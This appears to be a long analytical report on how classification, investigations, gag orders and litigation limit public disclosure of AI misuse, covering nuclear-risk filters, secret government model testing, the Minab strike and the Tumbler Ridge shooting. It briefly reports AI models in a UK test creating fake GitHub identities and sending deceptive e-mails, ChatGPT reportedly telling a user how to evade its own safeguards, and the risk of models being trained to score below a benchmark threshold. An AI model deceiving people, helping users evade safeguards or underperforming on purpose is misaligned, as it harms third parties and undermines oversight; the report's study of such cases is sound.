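Information about nuclear weapons follows a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons are "restricted data" from the moment they exist, without any official's decision, unless the government has declassified them. The definition also covers information produced outside government laboratories. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based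 on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether applying the Act to such information is constitutional.

How the Act applies to chatbots is equally unsettled. If a model worked out part of a bomb design from published physics, its answer might be restricted data even though no official had ever seen it. The developer could hardly publish the answer in a threat report and would also struggle to check it, because a government physicist who confirmed it could be revealing a secret.

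### Nuclear safety tests

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, worked around part of this problem. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern building a weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it, and Anthropic used it to build an automatic filter.

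The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' private conversations, so neither could show the other its best test material. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked the results. The filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

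Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, so only around 80 of 300 would have been harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts, but it would raise many false alarms across millions of conversations. In real use, the filter did wrongly flag some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless.

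Anthropic reports that the filter has caught dangerous content, but its only example involves its own testers, who didn't know the filter was running. It doesn't say how many real users have asked for help with nuclear weapons, though secrecy about bomb designs doesn't obviously prevent it from publishing that number. Its September 2026 report has sections on biology and conventional weapons but none on nuclear weapons. There may have been no serious cases, or Anthropic may have been unable or unwilling to describe them.

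Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the filter is irrelevant. Her argument seems too strong, since a model might help someone by combining published facts. But outsiders can't settle the question, because they would need both the NNSA's list and enough secret knowledge to judge Claude's answers.

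### Tests of new models

Much less is public about how the US government tests new models for hacking ability. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified benchmark, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to such models, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

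The order is public, but only participating companies receive the details of the scheme, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had still not released those details on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, speaking at a conference in August, didn't identify the companies involved or say which models the agency uses.

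Developers may not learn their own results either, since the order directs agencies to share them only "as appropriate". In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, points out that a developer can decline to hand over a model but can't see or contest the benchmark used to label it.

The scheme may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, the developers either complied voluntarily or faced pressure the order doesn't mention. VandeHei doesn't name the models or say what the tests found.

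The Commerce Department's testing centre was more open in late 2024, when it and its British counterpart published joint test results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder. That month the department announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but later removed the details from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

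In June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the new order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that story. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

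The British government has published more about recent tests of American models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed 19 actions that two named models took against real people and organisations during its tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive e-mails. The report also embarrassed the Institute, which had switched off safeguards and given the models internet access.

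These were unintended model actions in a test, not misuse, and the Institute would have struggled to keep them secret because it had to warn the GitHub users involved. Their disclosure still shows that a government can name an American developer's model and describe what it did without revealing how to repeat it.

### Naming the attackers

A threat report is much more persuasive when a government confirms who was behind the attack. But the government's best evidence often comes from spying, and publishing it would show the attackers how they were watched.

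After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea but published little evidence, saying it had to protect its sources. Several security researchers doubted the claim, and it was reasonable for them to ask for more evidence. The following month, The New York Times reported that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years earlier. That would explain the FBI's confidence, and the government apparently knew more than it could disclose. In 2018, US prosecutors published a detailed complaint against one of the alleged hackers.

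Governments can also influence an attribution without stating anything false. They might release only the evidence that points to one country, or ask a company to wait while they keep watching the attackers. Governments can also affect which cases companies find. Intelligence agencies concentrate on adversaries, so the leads they pass to developers are probably mostly about adversaries.

It is much harder to show that any of this has affected reports on AI. Anthropic said it worked with the authorities on the November 2025 espionage case, which it attributed to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Readers would have no way to tell if officials had influenced its account, though the cooperation alone doesn't show that they did.

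### Maven and the Minab school strike

When a government uses AI itself, the developer may see almost nothing. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was choosing targets with help from Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to suggest and rank targets and to match weapons to them. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

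Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He explained that "we don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

The Next Web objects that Amodei couldn't know whether someone had followed this principle without knowing how the military used the model. He may have been relying on the general procedure for approving strikes, which is some evidence that a person approved this strike but doesn't indicate how carefully that person checked the target.

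The Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility by June, though Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised a thorough investigation. Amnesty International USA notes that Trump said the strike was not "on purpose". It adds that a Senate committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Officials described the case as under investigation, so classification may not be the only reason for the delay.

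Newsweek also describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since software can work as designed on old data.

Journalists and human rights groups have reconstructed much of what happened on the ground and concluded that the weapon was probably an American Tomahawk missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an Iranian governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m. and that satellite images from 15 minutes earlier show no damage, but it also quotes a father who said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the attack began. Satellite images might settle the time, but only the military's records could show why the school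 was on a target list or whether Claude helped to put it there.

None of this establishes misuse. The military had permission to use Claude, and a mistaken strike based on old data isn't a deliberate attempt to harm children. If Claude had no part in selecting the target, the strike might not even be an AI incident.

In the OECD's incident monitor, the AI-generated summary of *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the deaths to a targeting error by a military AI system, "reportedly Claude". The explanation below the summary contradicts it, stating that "no direct harm or incident has occurred". A later entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), describes Claude's exact use as uncertain but still has "implicated" in its title. It would have been wiser to abstain here, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend when the evidence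 can't support even a rough estimate.

Amodei's ignorance also matters for detecting misuse in general. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but it can't check whether the military respects those limits if it can't see how the military uses the model.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this secrecy clearly protects people. Publishing the NNSA's list would help a bomb-maker word requests to evade the filter. A public hacking benchmark could show attackers which abilities worry officials most and let developers train their models to score below the threshold.

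Secrecy can also give defenders time. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials asked them to pause this work, partly because they feared China would steal it. This stayed secret for months. In December the NSA published a warning and advice on upgrading, and OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found. Banks and hospitals could have started upgrading sooner if they had known, but attackers would also have known sooner.

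The arguments for classification are strongest for technical details and intelligence sources. They are much weaker for the number of models the government has tested or rejected, because knowing that number would not help anyone hack a system or build a bomb.

### Whether secrecy hides allies more than adversaries

The US government's recent publications lean towards foreign models. The evaluations near the top of the Commerce centre's publications list, on the website of its parent agency, NIST, all concern Chinese models. One of them, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared six weeks after the reported pause.

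A plausible explanation other than political bias is that the Chinese models on the list are open-weight, so anyone can download them and the centre can test them without a developer's permission or a nondisclosure agreement. According to Defense One, the White House also excluded open-weight models from the new testing scheme. Most leading American models are closed, so the scheme's secrecy covers them. The result favours American companies whether or not anyone intended it.

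Other evidence suggests the opposite. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In November GAO, another part of the US government, published the safety failures of four American chatbots. All these documents are about what models can do, so they are only indirect evidence about who misuses them.

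Published misuse cases give a one-sided picture of how states use AI for hacking, because the states they show are mostly America's adversaries. The NSA is testing how well Anthropic's Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. This isn't misuse under Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic agreed to it. But if hackers working for one of those countries used Claude to study American networks, Anthropic would ban them and might well publish the case.

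Deliberate misuse inside an allied agency would be even harder to detect from outside, though the agency could report it without revealing its methods. In a 2013 letter to a senator, the NSA's inspector general gave a short paragraph to each of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers, several of them to spy on partners or former partners.

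## How open investigations and court orders delay or silence disclosure

Classified records can stay secret for decades, but criminal investigations usually end, and some of the evidence then comes out in court. In the meantime, the developer gradually loses control over what the public hears. Suppose the developer in the furniture-shop case catches the ring and calls the police. Under American federal law, the case could pass through these stages:

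| Stage | Who decides what becomes public | What the developer may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review and account ban | The developer | Its findings, within the limits of privacy law and its contracts |
| Referral to the police | The developer, though the police may ask it to wait | The same |
| Request to preserve records | The developer | The same, and normally the fact that it received the request |
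| Warrant or subpoena with a non-disclosure order | A judge | Its own findings, but not the existence of the warrant or subpoena |
| National security letter with a gag | The FBI, subject to court review | Its own findings, but nothing about the letter except as part of a wide numerical range |
| Charges | Prosecutors and a judge | Anything in the public court file, and its own findings unless a court forbids it |
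| Trial | A judge | Anything shown in open court |

The developer can legally publish its own findings for most of this time, but its lawyers will usually advise it to wait. A report could warn the rest of the ring, and defence lawyers could use any mistake in it against the developer's employees when they testify. British law is stricter, because from the moment of an arrest, courts can punish anyone who publishes material that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the trial.

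Evidence can disappear during a delay. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days if American police ask, and for another 90 if they ask again, but it warns that it may not keep the records without a request. To make that request in the furniture-shop case, the police would first have to know that a chatbot was involved and which company to ask.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote Canadian town. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and that staff had reviewed it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. About a dozen employees had debated whether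 to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026).

| Date | What happened | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account | Nothing |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack | Nothing about ChatGPT |
| 11–12 February | OpenAI meets provincial officials, then asks for a police contact | Nothing about ChatGPT |
| By 21 February | The press reports the ban | That OpenAI had flagged the attacker |
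| 26 February | OpenAI writes to the minister | That the attacker had a second account |
| April | Families file the first seven lawsuits | The families' allegations |
| September | Survivors file 30 more, and the province sues | Further allegations |
| 3 December | A US judge orders the release of the chats | Most of the conversations, from 8 December |

There was no investigation before the attack, so an investigation can't explain OpenAI's silence then. OpenAI also had a plausible legal reason for caution, since its threshold for disclosure resembled the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. Its conduct in the days after the attack is harder to explain. The website Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI met with British Columbia officials the next day, as previously arranged, and, according to the province, didn't mention the account. It asked the province for a contact in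 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) a day later. OpenAI may have wanted to give the information to investigators rather than politicians, which would have been reasonable, but it could have asked for the contact at the meeting.

O'Leary's letter also said that OpenAI had worked with mental-health and law-enforcement experts to make its referral criteria more flexible, because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot their target, method and timing. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. This work had begun "several months ago", apparently before the attack, so OpenAI might have caught the case by applying the new criteria to old files.

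Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon later said OpenAI would do so, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, according to the outlet's article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Without identifying anyone, OpenAI could publish how many old cases it rechecked and how many it referred.

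British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for reporting to police, and federal ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI didn't change its procedures quickly, according to The Logic. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April, Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued for openness about how companies decide whether to report users to police, instead of wider reporting.

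Wider reporting would send police to more people who pose no threat. Suppose a company flags 20,000 users a year for violent conversations, and ten of them will attack somebody. A looser rule that catches all ten by referring 2,000 people would also send police to 1,990 who would have hurt nobody. OpenAI gave the distress such visits cause as a reason for not reporting too readily. Only the developers have the numbers needed to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

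### When developers call the police

Anthropic referred two users to the police in 2026, and the public learned the details mainly from police records. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle, and he named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told The San Francisco Standard, which had obtained the police report, that he had been joking. He had not been arrested or charged by 4 September.

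About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night, she told it that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automatic monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

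Once a developer refers a case to the police, it can no longer keep it from becoming public on its own. Police reports and arrest records are often public in the United States, so reporters could reconstruct the Florida case within the developer's usual publication cycle. But the police can publish only what they receive, and Common Dreams reports that Anthropic gave officers no transcripts with the San Francisco call, which it dates to the previous year. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the threat was as serious as Anthropic said, and the police may have struggled to as well.

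The companies' published thresholds differ in their treatment of urgency:

| Rule | Published wording or substance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, at the time of the 2025 ban | An "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" |
| OpenAI, after the revision | Still an imminent and credible risk, but the user need not mention a target, method and time |
| Anthropic, from September 2026 | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to any person |

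Anthropic's wording looks broader because it doesn't require the harm to be imminent. However, it permits disclosure but doesn't commit the company to it. An earlier version of the policy covered consumer accounts but not business customers, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. The emergency exception may also restrict Anthropic more than its own policy does.

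Brinsa found no published account of who at Anthropic makes the decision or how quickly. He also cites a November 2026 study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, which found that Anthropic, Baidu and Meta explain at length what users may not do but say little about who responds to violations. The researchers could not find out who was accountable in Baidu's case.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-abuse reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 for the same period, along with 11.4 million banned accounts. Neither page gives the number of users the company reported to the police for threatening violence. That total might be in the dozens or the thousands, and no open investigation would prevent either company from publishing it.

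### Non-disclosure orders

When the authorities demand a user's data, a court can forbid the company to mention the demand. Section 2705(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lets the government request this nondisclosure order alongside a warrant, subpoena or court order for the data. The judge must grant it if there is reason to believe that disclosure will endanger someone's life or safety, lead a suspect to flee, cause evidence to be destroyed or witnesses to be intimidated, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation or delay a trial.

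The statute sets no maximum length for the order, which lasts "for such period as the court deems appropriate". The order's wording covers the existence of the legal demand, not the crime, so if the developer had found the refund fraud before a warrant arrived, it could in principle still publish a case study that didn't mention the warrant. Few lawyers would recommend this, because a suspect who read about his own methods would guess that somebody was investigating him.

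Twitter objected to a non-disclosure order that came with a search warrant, and it delayed handing over the data while it argued. The D.C. Circuit (2023) upheld both the order and a $350,000 penalty for the delay. Inside Privacy (2025) reports that two years later the same court struck down a different non-disclosure order, which covered subpoenas the government had not yet issued, because a judge can't assess the danger of disclosing a demand that doesn't exist yet.

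Outsiders may never be able to check whether judges apply this limit. Under a later ruling, the records that explain why a court issued an order can stay sealed, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*. Large technology companies receive thousands of these orders a year, according to Sen. Coons's office's *NDO Fairness Act*. On 31 August 2026, the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill to restrict the orders, as Rep. Scott Fitzgerald's office (2026) announced. The Senate version would require written findings and time limits, and would give users notice within five business days of an order's expiry, according to PolicyRisk's *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026).

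Even that reform would inform only the user, not the public. OpenAI already promises to tell users about a demand once an order expires, but a fraudster who receives that notice is unlikely to share it with researchers.

A federal grand jury decides in secret whether to bring charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure binds the jurors, court staff and prosecutors to secrecy, but generally not witnesses. A developer that receives a grand-jury subpoena may therefore disclose that it did, unless a separate order forbids it. A developer that cites only grand-jury secrecy is usually choosing to stay silent.

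### National security letters and the reporting bands

The FBI can demand some records without asking a judge first. *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023) explains that the FBI can use a national security letter to obtain a customer's identity and transaction records, but not the content of messages. The records must be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. A senior FBI official can forbid the company to mention the letter by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's life. The company can challenge the ban in court.

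Companies also may not publish the exact number of national security letters they receive. A 2015 law lets them choose among several sets of ranges instead. The narrowest ranges are 100 wide and combine all national security demands over a full year. The lowest range in each set starts at zero. Under one option, a company that received three secret surveillance orders and no letters could report only "0–499" for each.

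Twitter wanted to publish its exact figures for the second half of 2013, or at least narrower ranges such as 1–24. The FBI replied that the figures were classified. After reading the classified evidence, the appeal court accepted that foreign adversaries could use exact numbers to learn which services the government watched and which it didn't. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. EFF called the appeal court's ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to classification. The government's argument is reasonable for recent figures from a small company, where a jump from zero to three might alert a spy, but harder to accept for ten-year-old totals from a company with hundreds of millions of users.

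The AI companies' reports give only wide ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 national security demands for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0–99 for 2024, after a one-year delay. If the number of demands to OpenAI rose from 2 to 240 between two reports, the published figure would not change. An exact figure would give some idea of how often counterintelligence officers seek information about AI users, but it would not measure misuse, because the FBI can also ask about a suspect's innocent contacts.

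### What the counts of government requests show

Ordinary criminal requests are easier to follow because companies may publish exact totals:

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
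| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for users' conversations rose about elevenfold in 18 months. ChatGPT gained users and detectives learned that suspects confide in chatbots, so the rise doesn't show that crime involving ChatGPT grew as much. A murder suspect's chats may be useful evidence of his state of mind even if ChatGPT did nothing to help him. The totals include both such cases and real misuse, and neither company breaks the totals down by type of crime.

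In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over conversations from only 84 accounts, while the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that it linked to AI that whole year. This suggests that police seldom ask AI companies for evidence when they investigate AI-assisted fraud. OpenAI also disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests in those six months, and it didn't explain why it disclosed none for the other nine. The police may not have shown a real emergency, or OpenAI may have had no relevant data.

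### How lawsuits release records

A lawsuit gives a company another reason to keep quiet, because the plaintiffs can quote anything it publishes. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the attacker's account is useful to the families' lawyers, and other companies may conclude that they should explain less after a tragedy. During discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents, but a protective order often forbids the recipients to share them, as one did with the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case.

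The Tumbler Ridge litigation shows how the same process can force the release of records. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI should have called the police when it shut down the account (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia's government sued on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

The province had already asked OpenAI for the attacker's chat history, but its attorney general said the company refused to share it, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). The refusal was consistent with OpenAI's policy, which allows it to give user data to a government only under legal process or in an emergency, but it also suited a company that expected to be sued. In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order by the province's privacy commissioner to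 produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The American court ordered the disclosure that these requests had failed to obtain. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI and Altman had given no specific, compelling reason to keep the chats sealed. She also rejected an argument based on the Stored Communications Act. Advice on making weapons or explosives and some identifying details will stay secret, as the plaintiffs had requested. Because the ruling comes from a single trial judge, it doesn't settle how the Act applies to chatbots.

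Corley also noted that the media had already published much of the material, which weakened OpenAI's case for secrecy. In September the magazine Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT told the attacker how to get around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If the parties had settled in mediation, they would probably have agreed to keep the terms confidential, and nobody would have needed to file the chats in court. Eby blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, as The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports.

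Lawsuits can also expose decisions that never appear in a threat report. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says its systems flagged her stalker for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says in her complaint that staff restored the account the next day, after reviewing activity that included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". These are allegations, and her lawyers have a strong incentive to select the most damaging details. Threat reports have the opposite bias, since developers choose cases where they stopped someone.

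State governments have stronger tools than private plaintiffs because they can demand documents before suing. *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (Mealha, 2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general sent OpenAI a broad subpoena about users' safety in June 2026. OpenAI's answers go to the attorneys general, and the public may never see them unless a state uses them in court.

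The subpoena is about the safety of ChatGPT's own users, not mainly about misuse. Harm to users is also more likely to lead to a lawsuit than harm to other people, because the victim or the family can often find the conversations on a phone or computer and knows which company to sue. The nurse in the furniture-shop case has neither advantage. People who don't know they are under surveillance can't sue, and a company that hackers have robbed may prefer to keep the theft quiet. Many of these cases don't reach a criminal trial either, because American prosecutors can seldom arrest a scam boss in Cambodia or a state hacker in China.

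## How selective disclosure biases policy debates

Developers, prosecutors and judges each release some cases and withhold others, so the public hears about certain kinds of misuse far more often than others. Legislators who rely on published cases can easily conclude that the kind disclosed most often is also the most common.

### How a tenth of the cases can fill most of the record

Suppose *N* cases of one type of misuse occur, and a fraction *p* of them pass all four disclosure filters. The public record then contains *Np* cases of that type. The type's share of the record is *Np* divided by the sum of *Np* over all types.

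In a hypothetical year, state-linked hackers misuse AI in 100 cases, and employees misuse it inside businesses in 900. The public learns of 20% of the state-linked cases, because intelligence agencies look for them and developers like to write about them. It learns of only 0.5% of the business cases, most of which end with the employee being quietly fired.

| Type | Cases that occur | Share that becomes public | Public cases | Share of the record | True share |
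|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked | 100 | 20% | 20 | 82% | 10% |
| Inside businesses | 900 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 18% | 90% |

The bias depends on the ratio between the two values of *p*. A state-linked case is 40 times as likely to become public as a case of the other type, so if the true ratio of state-linked cases to the other type is 1 to 9, the ratio in the public record is about 4.4 to 1. If developers published ten times as many cases of both types, the public ratio would still be about 4.4 to 1.

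Each *p* is the product of the chances of passing all four filters. Suppose business cases have a 10% chance of detection, 50% of attribution, 50% of recording and 20% of disclosure, or 0.5% overall. For state-linked cases, the chances are 50%, 80%, 100% and 50%, or 20% overall. If every company published everything it had recorded, the state-linked share of the record would fall from 82% to 64%. That is still more than six times the true share, because most business cases were filtered out before the disclosure stage.

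Trends in public cases can also mislead. If businesses get twice as good at detecting misuse, their public cases double from 4.5 to 9, just as they would if employees misused AI twice as often. After studying 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk offenders and expanded its monitoring to cover the warning signs it had found. A repeat of the study would therefore probably find more high-risk offenders even if their number hadn't changed.

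Mengesha and colleagues consider trends safer than totals as long as the biases are stable, since a constant *p* cancels out when an analyst divides one year's count by another's. For misuse, *p* is unlikely to stay constant, because developers keep improving their detectors.

### Bounds and overlapping lists

An analyst who doesn't know *p* can still give a range for it. Suppose the record contains 20 state-linked cases and five business cases. If between 10% and 50% of state-linked cases become public, the true number is between 40 and 200. If between 0.2% and 5% of business cases become public, the true number is between 100 and 2,500. State-linked cases therefore make up between 2% and 67% of the total. That range is wide, but it excludes the 80% share found by simply counting the 25 recorded cases.

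Mengesha and colleagues ask experts for a plausible range where data are missing. They give no estimate if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom or if the experts can't agree. The range for business cases, 100 to 2,500, is narrow enough because the top is only 25 times the bottom.

Two separate lists of the same kind of case allow a better estimate. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose a developer lists 60 hacking operations and a security company lists 40, with 12 on both lists. The security company found 12 of the developer's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all operations, its 40 cases are a fifth of the total, which must be 200. In general:

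*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of operations on both. The two lists together contain 88 different operations, so an estimated 112 are on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Companies that tip each other off break this assumption. If the developer told the security company about 20 more of its cases, the second list would grow to 60 and the overlap to 32, and the estimate would drop to about 113. Missed matches raise the estimate. If an outsider recognised only four of the 12 shared cases, the estimate would triple to 600. The method also can't count cases that neither company could have seen, such as those a business handles entirely on its own.

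Outsiders can seldom find the overlap in practice, because developers use their own labels for offenders. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and hacking groups, lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for the September 2026 report alone. Even one company's labels can change. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls a Chinese group GTG-1002, but the September 2026 report apparently calls the same group GTG-10002, so a careless researcher would count it twice.

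Publishing technical traces would solve much of this problem. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that such traces let victims recognise the same campaign. The November 2025 report included no traces, named no victims, and didn't connect the group to any name that other companies use. If a security company had described the same break-ins, outsiders couldn't have matched the two accounts.

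Anthropic itself matched the Russian group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks to one that other companies had reported. It pointed readers to Microsoft's report and wrote that its own findings were consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name security companies already used. A researcher who finds the case in both companies' reports can now count it once.

Companies that already share traces privately could compare their lists and publish only *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m*, which would not identify anyone. They would have to leave out cases that one company had learned of from another. The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange proposed by Mittelsteadt and colleagues would pool warning signs from AI developers, cloud companies and others, and could do the same on a larger scale.

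### One espionage case before Congress

Anthropic published its espionage report on 13 November 2025. Less than two weeks later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited it in a letter asking the company to testify. The hearing took place on 17 December, and the committee published the transcript as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Members of both parties treated the case as a turning point, but they drew different conclusions from it. Josh Brecheen, a Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said that the proof of concept now existed and that Congress should expect more such attacks. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, wanted a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Seth Magaziner, also a Democrat, used the case to criticize President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

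Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, asked for government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat information, and more AI tools for defenders. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

The case is a good argument for sharing information, because the attackers went after about 30 organisations and each could see only the attack on itself. It is a weaker argument for restricting chips. As Graham acknowledged in written testimony, the attackers used an American model running on American infrastructure, so chip controls wouldn't have stopped them. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, argued that if China built equally good models, American companies would have no way to put safeguards in them. That concern is reasonable, but it is based on a prediction about Chinese models, not on anything that happened in this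 attack.

The hearing focused on foreign states and critical infrastructure. Fraud makes up most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, but it came up only briefly, when the chairman, Andy Ogles, mentioned cloned voices and forged IDs. No member asked Graham how many other cases of misuse Anthropic had investigated. When Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security could see of such incidents, Graham said he wasn't familiar with the details.

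Delia Ramirez submitted a written statement about a different danger, the department's own use of facial recognition and of AI to review social media posts. None of her examples came from an AI developer.

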